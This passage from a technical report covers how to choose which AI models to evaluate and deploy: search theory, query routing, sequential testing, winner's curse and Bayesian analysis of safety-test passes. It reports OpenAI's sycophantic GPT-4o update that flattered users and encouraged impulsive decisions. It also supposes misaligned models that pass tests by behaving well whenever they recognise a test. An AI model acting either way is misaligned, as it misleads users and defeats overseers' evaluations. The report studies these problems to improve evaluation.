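The rule also works under some restrictions on the order of evaluation. For instance, a developer cannot evaluate a fine-tuned model before it has the base model. If each candidate becomes available after one particular other candidate, the selector can adjust the reservation values to account for the candidates that each evaluation makes available, and evaluating the available candidate with the highest adjusted value is still optimal. Beyhaghi and Cai credit this result to Boodaghians and colleagues. But if a candidate can become available after any one of several others,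 even guaranteeing a small fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard.

### Deploying a candidate without evaluating it

A selector can deploy a candidate without evaluating it, as a buyer does when installing a vendor's update on the day it comes out. Search theorists call this option non-obligatory inspection, and it can be worth a lot. In the example with A and B, the selector can evaluate B and, if B is worthless, deploy A without evaluating it. A is then the only candidate left, so the selector would deploy it whatever the evaluation showed. Skipping that evaluation raises the net payoff from 64.5 to 69.

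Whether to test a candidate now depends on a second number as well. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, call it the backup price. It is the value u of the alternative at which the selector is indifferent between deploying the candidate untested and paying to evaluate it:

E[max(u − V, 0)] = c

The left side is the average loss an evaluation avoids by revealing that the alternative is better. For B, the equation is 0.9 × u = 5, so the backup price is about 5.6. The selector should deploy B untested if the alternative is worth less than 5.6, evaluate B if the alternative is worth between 5.6 and 150, and ignore B if the alternative is worth more than 150.

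Ranking candidates by σ no longer works, because the right way to treat B depends on the value of the other candidates. Scully and Terenin trace the failure to one step in the proof of the original rule. That step requires that a candidate worth evaluating against one alternative is also worth evaluating against any worse alternative. This is false with non-obligatory inspection, because if the alternative is bad enough, the selector should deploy the candidate without paying to evaluate it.

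The best policy is NP-hard to find but has a fairly simple structure. The selector never considers more than one candidate for deployment without evaluation. It changes the order of evaluation at most once, and then follows Weitzman's rule. Beyhaghi and Cai describe these results and a practical shortcut. In the shortcut, the selector picks one candidate in advance that it will never evaluate, treats that candidate's average value as a payoff it already has, and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. It calculates the expected payoff with each candidate in that role, and with none, then follows the plan with the highest. Guha and colleagues showed in 2008 that this always secures at least 80 per cent of the best possible payoff. In the example, the selector chooses A for the role and gets the full 69.

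Deploying a model untested can be the best choice on average and still be too risky. In the earlier example, the cautious model is worth 50 and the bolder one is worth 60, or minus 200 if it fails, which has a 1 per cent probability. Evaluating the bolder model saves 250 one time in a hundred, or 2.5 on average, so a selector who cares about the average should deploy it untested if the evaluation costs more than 2.5. A selector who tolerates at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster cannot deploy it untested, and should pay up to 9.9 to evaluate it or choose the cautious model if the evaluation costs more.

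### When the distribution is unknown

Using Weitzman's rule requires knowing the distribution of each candidate's value, but a developer using a new training method may know little about it. Small errors do little harm in the example with values from 0 to 1. A selector who uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8 still nets 0.783, and one who uses 0.9 nets 0.75. Setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low because the selector runs more evaluations.

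A bigger difficulty is that the selector also learns from each score what to expect from later candidates. Suppose a new training method is either poor, in which case every run is worth 50, or good, in which case each run is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100. Each evaluation costs 5. If the first run is worth 50, the method is poor and the developer should stop, because another run would be worth the same. If it is worth 60, the method is good and the developer should continue, because another evaluation has an expected gain of 20. No single threshold can produce this policy, since the developer accepts a 50 but keeps searching after a 60.

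Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, separate two effects of a good score. It raises the value of the best candidate so far, which is a reason to stop, but it may also raise expectations of future candidates, which is a reason to continue. Simple thresholds are optimal when the first effect always outweighs the second. If the selector sees every score, this holds only under very restrictive conditions.

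The conditions are much milder if the selector learns the exact score only of candidates that beat the current best. This would happen if the selector stopped each evaluation as soon as the candidate could no longer win. The selector then can't tell poor scores apart, and they can only lower its expectations, so its beliefs change less. Having less information simplifies the best rule but doesn't make the selector better off, since a selector who sees every score can always ignore some of that information.

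The selector may also be learning about several vendors, each with its own unknown distribution. According to Lehrer and Li, Adam showed in 2001 that a version of Weitzman's rule is still optimal here as long as further results from a vendor never raise that vendor's reservation value. The training-method example violates this condition because the first score of 60 rules out the poor method, which raises the vendor's reservation value.

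*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) gives a practical algorithm for when the distribution is unknown and applies it to choosing among a language model's responses to a single prompt. The usual method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of responses, scores each with a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper treats each response as a box that can be opened for a fee. The boxes' values all come from the same distribution, which the algorithm has to learn as it opens them.

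The algorithm stops when the best score reaches an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, a figure that the true reservation value is unlikely to exceed. With few scores, the bound is high and the algorithm keeps generating. As scores accumulate, the bound usually falls towards the true value. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ and the cost is c, the reservation value is μ ln(μ/c), so an upper bound on the mean is enough to calculate the threshold. With a mean of 10 and a cost of 1, the reservation value is 23.0, but a selector who knows only that the mean is probably below 12 would wait for a score of 29.8.

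Real reward scores vary greatly in scale from prompt to prompt, so the version for language models adds some steps:

1. After a minimum number of responses, it fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores, after a transformation, to estimate how good the rare best responses are.
2. From this curve it estimates the 99th percentile of the scores for the prompt.
3. It converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, treating anything at or above the 99th percentile as certain to be accepted.
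4. It calculates an upper bound on the reservation value in these units and stops if the best response so far reaches it.

A second version ignores the costs and stops at a chosen acceptance rate. Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, drawing from 960 responses for each combination. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the second version needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer responses than generating a fixed number with the same average quality, with the largest reductions at the highest targets. When the adaptive and fixed-number methods generated the same number of responses on average, the adaptive method found the better response more than 54 per cent of the time at most cost levels, counting ties as half.

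A selector choosing among whole models should probably expect smaller savings. In the theoretical version for exponential scores, the bound adds a safety margin to the estimated mean. At 90 per cent confidence, that margin stays at its maximum of 50 per cent until the selector has about 350 scores. A developer with only five training runs would do better to start from the scores of earlier model generations and widen the estimate to allow for the new method.

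### Candidates from the same training run

Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general data. Evaluating one model from a pretraining run changes what the evaluator should expect from the other models from that run, so reservation values calculated at the start become outdated.

Suppose a pretraining run has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each model built on it has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. If it is flawed, all of them are worthless. Each evaluation costs 6. Initially, each model has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, which gives it a reservation value of 80. If the first model tested proves worthless, the chance that the run is sound drops to 29 per cent, and the second model's reservation value falls to 65. A candidate from a different run with a reservation value of 70 should then be evaluated before the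 second model.

The natural way to extend Weitzman's rule is to recalculate after each evaluation. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) proves that this works reasonably well for a related problem, in which the selector minimizes the sum of the chosen candidate's value and the evaluation costs, as a buyer might when looking for the cheapest adequate model. The paper compares the rule with the best policy that fixes its order of evaluation in advance but can stop at any time. The rule's expected total is at most 4.428 times that policy's if the selector updates its beliefs using only the fact that the search has not yet stopped, and at most 5.828 times if it uses the exact value of each candidate evaluated.

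The cruder update has the better guarantee, although it may not do better in practice. It also needs far less data. If a selector knows the correlations only from past examples, a manageable number of examples is enough for the cruder update. Gergatsouli and Tzamos state that the exact update is impossible to learn this way.

A guarantee that the total will be at most four times the best possible is still weak, and Chawla and colleagues ruled out any such guarantee for efficient policies when the goal is to maximise value minus costs. For a developer with a few pretraining runs, the main practical lesson is to test one model from each promising run before testing several from the same run, unless the first result is good enough to justify staying with that run.

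### A test on routing queries

Fisch and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried Weitzman's approach on a routing problem. A router sends each user query to one of several models, called specialists, aiming for a good answer at low cost. It starts with a cheap estimate of how well each specialist will do, based on similar past queries. It can also pay for a more accurate estimate, for example by letting a specialist begin its reasoning and judging the first few words. Each specialist is a box, and paying for the better estimate opens it. The router can also choose a specialist without opening its box.

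The router never sees an answer's quality before choosing, so opening a box gives it only a better estimate. Fisch and colleagues prove that Weitzman's framework still applies if the estimate equals the expected quality given the evidence, and if the specialists' results are independent once the router knows the query and the cheap estimates. A noisy evaluation can therefore fit the framework if the selector treats its result as an average of the possible values, though testing one candidate repeatedly is a harder problem.

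Pandora's Router treats the better estimates as normally distributed around predictions made from the cheap ones. It uses simulations to choose at most one specialist to keep as a fallback without getting its better estimate, and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. After each better estimate, it updates its predictions for the other specialists, because a difficult query lowers every specialist's chances of answering well and some of the models are near copies of each other.

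The three tests used mathematical problems with two models, factual questions with three systems that differed in what they could look up, and EmbedLLM, a benchmark with more than 100 models. The table gives the total loss, which is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight plus the cost of the better estimates.

| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions | EmbedLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
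| Better estimates for every specialist | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Better estimates when the cheap ones are close | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's Router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

Pandora's Router did at least as well as every alternative in all three tests. On EmbedLLM it paid for fewer than four better estimates per query on average, out of more than 100 available. But the figures are averages over a wide range of assumed costs, and the highest costs account for most of the 2.356. At individual cost levels, the router's lead over all the alternatives was usually not statistically significant, and when better estimates were very expensive, using only the cheap estimates sometimes did slightly better.

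The third method in the table is a rule of thumb that obtains better estimates when the leading specialists are closely matched. It performed nearly as well as Pandora's Router, but it was given the number of evaluations that Pandora's Router had chosen. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing how much to evaluate, and less from choosing which candidates to evaluate.

Fisch and colleagues also let a specialist decide whether to pay for a better estimate of its own ability before claiming a query at a posted price. The choice of specialist improved when the price was based on accurate estimates of the competing specialists. When the price was based on the cheap estimates, the specialist often increased its profit while the choice of specialist got worse.

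Choosing a model for each query is much less risky than choosing a single model to deploy. A router makes thousands of similar choices, so it can learn the distributions from past queries, and each mistake affects only one answer. Someone choosing a single model may have only a dozen earlier releases to learn from, and a mistake affects every user. A small, cheap model can also be the best choice for an easy query even if it would be a poor choice for handling every query.

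A selector could deploy several models behind a router instead of choosing one, but each would need its own safety evaluation first.

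## Deciding how much to test each candidate

Weitzman's rule assumes that testing a candidate reveals its exact value, but a benchmark score is an estimate. A model that can answer 80 per cent of all possible questions will usually score between 76 and 84 per cent on a sample of 400, because the standard error is 2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. The selector therefore has to decide how many questions to give each candidate, and weak candidates may need fewer than the leaders.

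### How the number of items depends on the gap

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of items. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

Suppose two models each answer about 80 per cent of questions correctly, and the selector picks whichever scores higher. The table shows roughly how many questions each model must answer to keep the selector's chance of picking the worse one to 5 per cent. The right-hand column assumes that both models answer the same questions and that one is right and the other wrong on 10 per cent of them.

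| True gap | Different items for each model | Same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 540 | 170 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 670 |
| 1 point | 8,700 | 2,700 |
| Half a point | 35,000 | 11,000 |

When the accuracy gap between two models is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many test items. Testing both models on the same items helps reduce the number needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores.

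The number of test items needed per candidate grows slowly as candidates are added. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which borrows the basic method for a problem in game theory, tests each of K candidates on a number of items proportional to log(K/p)/ε² to find one within ε of the best, with error probability p. At a 5 per cent error probability, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds only about 40 per cent to the items per candidate. With median elimination, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates, the average number of items per candidate does not grow with K.

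### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". Each candidate is an arm, and testing it on one item is a pull. In the fixed-confidence version, the selector sets an acceptable chance of choosing wrongly and tries to use as few items as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the selector has a set number of items and tries to minimize the chance of choosing wrongly.

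For fixed confidence, the characteristic time measures how hard it is to tell a set of candidates apart. Multiplying it by 2.65 gives the minimum average number of answers that any method needs to keep the error probability to 5 per cent. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) calculates a characteristic time of 3,481 for 34 image classifiers, the best two of which are 1.6 points apart, so the minimum is about 9,200 answers. For 11 language models tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the characteristic time is 5,602 and the minimum is about 14,800 answers. Reducing the error probability to 1 per cent raises both minimums by about 70 per cent.

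These totals cover all the candidates together, and an efficient method runs most of the tests on the leader and its closest rivals. One such method, T3C, picks a likely leader at random according to current beliefs and finds the rival hardest to tell apart from that leader. It then tests one of the two, chosen with equal probability.

The best-known method for a fixed budget is successive halving, also called sequential halving. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) sets out the steps:

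1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, rounded up, where K is the number of candidates.
2. In each round, test every remaining candidate on the same number of items.
3. Discard the half with the lowest scores.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

With eight models and a budget of 4,800 answers, each of the three rounds uses 1,600. All eight models answer 200 items each in the first round, the best four answer 400 more each in the second, and the two finalists answer 800 more each in the third. Equal testing would give every model 600 items.

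Suppose the best of the eight models is right 80 per cent of the time, the next 78 per cent and the other six 70 per cent. Equal testing picks the wrong model about 20 per cent of the time. Successive halving does so about 16 per cent of the time if the selector judges each round only on that round's answers. If the selector also counts the finalists' earlier answers, each finalist is judged on 1,400 answers and the error rate drops to about 10 per cent. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) explains a related method, successive rejects, which always counts earlier answers and discards one candidate per round instead of half.

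Halving is weakest in its early rounds. According to *Bandits with many optimal arms* (2021), it has no guarantee when each candidate gets fewer than about 1/gap² answers, which is 2,500 for a gap of 2 points. With 200 items in the first round, the best model should outscore the weak ones but could be eliminated if four others were nearly as good. Giving every candidate the same number of items can also be wasteful if some candidates' scores vary more than others'. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) generalises halving to such cases.

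With a fixed budget, the selector also can't tell whether the budget was too small. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) cites a proof by Carpentier and Locatelli that, in hard cases, the error probability cannot fall faster than roughly exp(−T/(H log K)). T is the budget, K is the number of candidates, and H is a measure of difficulty that grows as the candidates get closer in performance. Because the selector doesn't know H in advance, the selector doesn't know how large T should be.

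Testing is expensive when people have to score the outputs. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in machine translation in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. After an initial round of scoring all models, one of their methods picks the next model to score with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader is twice as likely to be picked as the runner-up. They prove that this is optimal if scores are equally noisy for every model and the aim is a correct ranking in which each place has weight 1/rank². Uneven testing can be unfair if the texts differ in difficulty, since a model with few scores may have been tested only on hard ones. The researchers correct for this by estimating each text's difficulty and predicting the missing scores.

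### Weighing the cost of another batch

Best-arm identification requires the selector to choose a budget or an error probability but provides no way to judge how much testing is worthwhile. The Gittins index provides one by extending the reservation value to candidates that the selector can test a little at a time.

Suppose the selector has partly tested a candidate and also has an alternative worth α for certain. If α is high enough, further testing isn't worth its cost. The candidate's Gittins index is the lowest α at which the selector should stop testing it. The selector finds it by working backwards. Once the candidate has completed the benchmark with estimated value s, the selector gets the larger of s and α. At any earlier stage n, the selector's prospects are worth

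V(n) = max(α, −c + E[V(n + 1)])

where c is the cost of the next batch of items and E is the average over its possible results. The index is higher for a candidate that looks good, is still uncertain or is cheap to test. The selector always tests the candidate with the highest index next, and stops when that candidate has already completed the benchmark.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, turned this into a tool called GittinsEval. Its general version starts with an accuracy estimate of 50 per cent for every candidate, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After each batch, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new score. A model that gets 7 of its first 8 items right has a raw score of 87.5 per cent, but its estimate is 71 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13 points. A model that gets 18 of 24 right has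 an estimate of 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

If the selector has to choose before testing is complete, GittinsEval recommends the candidate whose estimate minus one standard deviation is highest. This value is 58 for the model with 8 answers and 61 for the model with 24, so it recommends the model with 24.

Xie and colleagues tested GittinsEval on stored answers so they could check its choices against complete results. The candidates were configurations, such as combinations of a model, a prompt and a temperature setting. They used 122 configurations for school mathematics problems, 103 for questions about everyday physics and 152 models for open-ended instructions. Each of these sets had 805 to 1,000 items. They also used the 57 subjects of MMLU, each with 1,500 configurations made from 15 models and 100 prompt templates.

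Xie and colleagues found that GittinsEval often chose a configuration almost as good as the best for 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of testing every configuration in full. Its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1 to 10 per cent of that cost. On the mathematics problems, testing just one configuration on the full set takes 0.8 per cent of the answers needed to test them all.

A new user might save less than Xie and colleagues did, because they chose the rule's exchange rate between accuracy and cost after trying several on the same benchmarks. When all answers cost the same, their rate treats one point of accuracy as worth the cost of 100 answers. The better of their two versions also took its starting estimates from average scores in the data it was tested on. A new user would have to get these estimates from similar tasks. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes independent candidates,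 normally distributed errors and a selector who deploys only a fully tested candidate.

### Why frequent checking causes errors

A simpler approach is to check the scores after each batch and stop as soon as the difference between two models looks significant. This produces false positives more often than the significance level allows for. If two models are equally good, an evaluator who checks once at the 5 per cent level will wrongly find a difference 5 per cent of the time. If the evaluator checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to 14 per cent. It is 19 per cent with ten checks and 37 per cent with a hundred. With no limit on the number of checks, the evaluator is certain to find a false difference eventually.

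One solution is to require stronger evidence at every check. In Stuart Pocock's 1977 version, the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and uses the same stricter threshold at each. With ten checks, the difference must exceed about 2.56 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent.

Arviv and colleagues applied Pocock's method to the 206 models on their image-and-text leaderboard. Estimating a model's score to within 3 points took about 15 per cent of the items, 2 points took 30 per cent, and 1.5 points took about half. They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the gap in scores was larger than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60 per cent of the items. When it was below 1.2 points, the evaluator typically needed the whole benchmark and often still could not tell which model was better.

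The sequential method used by Arviv and colleagues separated 76 per cent of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55 per cent. The comparison favours the sequential method, which could use all 14,400 items when a pair was close. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs at once. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce about nine or ten false differences.

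### Tests that allow a check after every item

Pocock's method requires the evaluator to plan the number of checks in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the evaluator checks and whenever testing stops. The evaluator can build such a test by betting against the claim being tested.

To test the claim that a new model is no better than the old one, the evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and looks only at items that exactly one of the models gets right. Before each of these items, the evaluator bets a fraction of the money, at even odds, that the new model is the one that gets it right. If the models are equally good, these bets are fair, and if the new model is worse, they lose money on average, so the expected amount never rises above 1 in either case.

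Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the money reaches 20. If this happened more than 5 per cent of the time, the average holding would exceed 1, which is impossible. By this result, known as Ville's inequality, the evaluator can reject the claim whenever the money reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

The money grows faster when the gap between the models is larger. If the new model wins 70 per cent of the disagreements, the best fraction to bet is 0.4, and the money takes about 36 disagreements to reach 20. If it wins 55 per cent, the best fraction is 0.1 and the money takes about 600 disagreements. When the models disagree on a tenth of the items, the first case is a 4-point gap and takes about 360 items, and the second is a 1-point gap and takes about 6,000. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the best fraction and has to adjust the bets along the way, which takes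 more items.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting to decide whether to keep an updated model. Its method, SOLD, classifies an update as better, worse or unchanged within a tolerance. It is meant for cases where people have to label the answers but a second AI model can act as a cheap, imperfect judge. SOLD starts with the judge's predictions for all the prompts and uses human labels to correct them.

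Zhou and colleagues show that concentrating labels on prompts where the judge's prediction is uncertain can slow the test badly. Suppose the judge predicts with 99 per cent confidence that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. If people rarely label such prompts, each label has to count for many unlabelled prompts, so a single surprise would cause the bettor a huge loss. To be sure of never going bankrupt, the bettor can make only small bets, and the money grows slowly even if no surprise occurs. SOLD therefore makes the probability of labelling each prompt at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction.

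Zhou and colleagues tested SOLD by replaying updates for which they already knew every outcome. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases on a set of general-knowledge questions marked by humans. It also needed the fewest in all 8 cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. On MMLU-Pro, labelling random prompts took 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD without the judge's predictions, and 1.4 times as many when those predictions were used as well. Most of the saving therefore came from the judge's predictions, and a smaller part from choosing which prompts to label. SOLD made no wrong decisions in these replays.

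Bayesian methods handle repeated checks differently. They update a probability distribution for the model's score, and the update depends only on the data and the starting beliefs, not on why the evaluator stopped testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. It stops testing once the interval that should contain the true score with 97 per cent probability is less than 5 points wide, or once more data barely narrows that interval.

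Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten attempts per item. Stopping early saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. Testing took longest when performance was middling. Stopping early saved more attempts with scores on a continuous scale than with right-or-wrong marks, because each continuous score gives more information.

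These intervals are only as reliable as the statistical model that produces them. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so about 80 per cent of the time. Rare behaviour is also hard to detect, because a model that does something dangerous once in 500 attempts looks perfectly consistent until the first occurrence. For scores below 1 per cent, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop testing. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

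### When models are too close to separate

Early stopping saves less testing as candidates become more alike. *Are We Testing Too Much?* points out that close models may need almost the full benchmark, and that fixed-budget methods only move tests from one candidate to another. Early stopping also saves less when an update's true gain is close to the tolerance. In four of the general-knowledge cases that Zhou and colleagues studied, the gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, and labelling every prompt on which the two versions gave different answers would have taken, on average, less than twice as many labels as SOLD.

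But a selector who wants a good model often doesn't need to tell close ones apart. Suppose the selector tests two models with accuracy around 80 per cent on 400 items each, using different items for each model, and takes the higher scorer. If their true accuracies are 1 point apart, the selector picks the worse model 36 per cent of the time and loses 0.36 points of accuracy on average. If they are 4 points apart, the selector picks the worse model 8 per cent of the time and loses 0.31 points on average. The average loss is never more than about half a point, whatever the gap.

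GittinsEval can stop so early because it is designed to achieve a high value after costs, without having to prove which candidate is best. Arviv and colleagues' tests similarly let the evaluator declare two models equivalent if they are within 2 points of each other. The selector can then choose between them on price, speed or safety test results.

### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores creates a bias called the winner's curse. Each score is the candidate's true value plus a chance error. A candidate is more likely to score highest if its error is positive, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if every score was unbiased before the selection.

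The bias is easiest to calculate when all n candidates are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ. The winner is then simply the luckiest. The chance that every error is below zσ is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The winner's average error is therefore

σ × ∫ z n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of z. For 20 candidates the integral is 1.87. With a standard error of 2 points, the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is. The bias is 1.1 points for two candidates, 2.3 for five and 5.0 for a hundred.

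Suppose a developer's current model has a well-established score of 80, and the developer tests 20 new variants whose true scores are all 79. The best variant will score about 82.7 by luck, so the developer will replace the current model with a worse one. A threshold rule has the same problem, because a lucky score can end the search too early. Suppliers can also exploit it by submitting many variants of one model.

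Scores are still biased under successive halving. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, with this method, the chosen candidate's average score is too high and the rejected candidates' average scores are too low. Testing all candidates on the same items reduces the bias somewhat, because they then share part of the error, and the shared part can't affect who wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias for 20 equally good candidates drops from 3.7 points to 2.6.

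One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average of all the candidates. If true values have a standard deviation of τ around a mean m, the best estimate for a candidate with score x is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (x − m)

Suppose τ and σ are both 2 points. The winner of 20 candidates will score about 5.3 points above the mean, and the formula halves that lead to 2.6. If τ is 6 points, the winner's lead is mostly real and the formula removes only a tenth of it. The selector can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores. GittinsEval's updates also shrink estimates, which is why 7 right out of 8 gave an estimate of only 71 per cent.

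When all candidates have the same standard error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the selector deploys the same model but expects less from it. When some candidates have had less testing than others, shrinkage can change the order, because the least-tested candidates' scores shrink the most. It can also underrate a model from a new training method that really is far better than the rest, because the formula discounts much of its lead as luck.

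The other remedy is to test the winner again on items kept unused until the choice is made. These items had no part in the choice, so the new score is unbiased. If the selector gave 20 candidates 400 items each, another 400 for the winner adds only 5 per cent to the total. Retesting several finalists and taking the highest new score brings back a smaller version of the same bias.

### When the tests leave out what matters

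A fresh test set corrects for luck, but it measures the same qualities as the old one. Measuring those qualities more precisely helps little when other qualities also matter, as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users.

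OpenAI finished releasing the model on 25 April. By 27 April, it could see that the model was sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI could limit the damage because it still had the earlier model.

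None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing a model measured sycophancy. Running those tests on more items would have given more precise estimates of other qualities, on which the model did score well. A larger A/B test could have made things worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and more data on what they liked would have made OpenAI more confident in the release.

The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' judgment. OpenAI agreed that it should have listened to the testers more and said it would in future block releases based on such judgments, even when the metrics look good. But the testers' complaint was vague, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. A company that held back every model that made somebody uneasy would reject many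 good ones, and OpenAI published no figures on how often such impressions are right.

A cheaper option is to spread the testing budget over more kinds of behaviour. Adding 1,000 items to a 10,000-item test reduces its standard error by about 5 per cent, whereas using them to test a behaviour that nobody has measured would show how often it occurs to within about 3 percentage points. Sycophancy was an obvious behaviour to test in GPT-4o, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

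## Discarding models until one passes a safety test

The simplest policy for a developer that tests models for dangerous behaviour before release is to discard any model that fails, then train and test new ones until one passes. Recall, the option of returning to an earlier candidate, is of little use here because every earlier candidate has failed. The only alternative to training another model is to deploy nothing new.

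### How much a pass proves

How far the developer can trust the model that finally passes depends on three rates. A share p of training runs produce an aligned model, meaning one whose aims the selector would accept. Aligned models pass the test with probability a, and misaligned models pass with probability b, the false pass rate. A run is therefore aligned and passes with probability pa, and is misaligned and passes with probability (1 − p)b. By Bayes' rule,

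P(aligned given pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The denominator is the chance that a run passes, so the developer needs 1/(pa + (1 − p)b) runs on average to get one that passes.

In a made-up example, one training run in ten produces an aligned model, and the test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90 per cent of the time. Of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

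If misaligned models also pass 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because they behave well whenever they recognise a test, the chance is still 10 per cent after a pass. The developer gets that pass after only 1.1 runs on average, so they can mistake the result of a useless test for good luck. The table compares these two tests with two stricter ones, keeping p at 0.1.

| Test | a | b | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs |
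|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Useless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Higher pass mark | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% | 14.7 |
| Two independent tests, both required | 0.81 | 0.01 | 90% | 11.1 |

A developer who has the resources for more runs can use a test that fails many aligned models, as long as it fails a larger share of misaligned ones.

These figures assume a new model for every attempt. If the developer instead gives each model up to five tries at the original test, and the errors are independent, a misaligned model has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. The chance that a passing model is aligned then drops from 50 per cent to 21 per cent.

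### Why earlier failures can matter

If runs are independent and the developer knows the three rates, a model that passes after five failures is as trustworthy as one that passes at once. The sixth model is a new draw, so a pass gives it the same 50 per cent chance of being aligned as it would give the first. The winner's curse also does not grow with each failure, because the developer accepts the first model to meet a fixed standard instead of picking the highest of many scores.

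In practice the developer doesn't know p, and failures are evidence about it. Suppose a new training method is equally likely to be good, with 30 per cent of its runs aligned, or poor, with 2 per cent. With the original test, a run passes 34 per cent of the time if the method is good and 11.6 per cent of the time if it is poor. A first run that passes has a 63 per cent chance of being aligned:

(0.27 + 0.018) / (0.34 + 0.116) = 0.63

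Five failures in a row have a probability of 12.5 per cent if the method is good and 54 per cent if it is poor, so five failures lower the chance that the method is good from 50 to 19 per cent. If the sixth run passes, the model it produced has only a 41 per cent chance of being aligned. If ten runs fail before one passes, that chance is 24 per cent.

Successive runs are usually related in this way, because they share training data, code and the people who devised the method. So after several failures, changing the method can be better than repeating it. In the example, the sixth run has a 16 per cent chance of passing. The first run of an unrelated method with the same initial prospects has a 23 per cent chance, and a model that passed would have the full 63 per cent chance of being aligned. But truly unrelated methods are hard to find. If alignment is harder than researchers think, most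 of their ideas will have a low p, and failures with one should lower expectations for the others.

Earlier failures can also make a pass more reassuring. Suppose the developer knows that one run in ten is aligned but doesn't know whether the test works, and considers a false pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9 equally likely. If the first run passes, it has only a 17 per cent chance of being aligned, because the most likely explanation is that the test passes nearly everything. The chance rises to 35 per cent if the pass follows one failure and 50 per cent if it follows five, since a test with a false pass rate of 0.9 would almost never fail five runs in a row.

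### When to stop training new models

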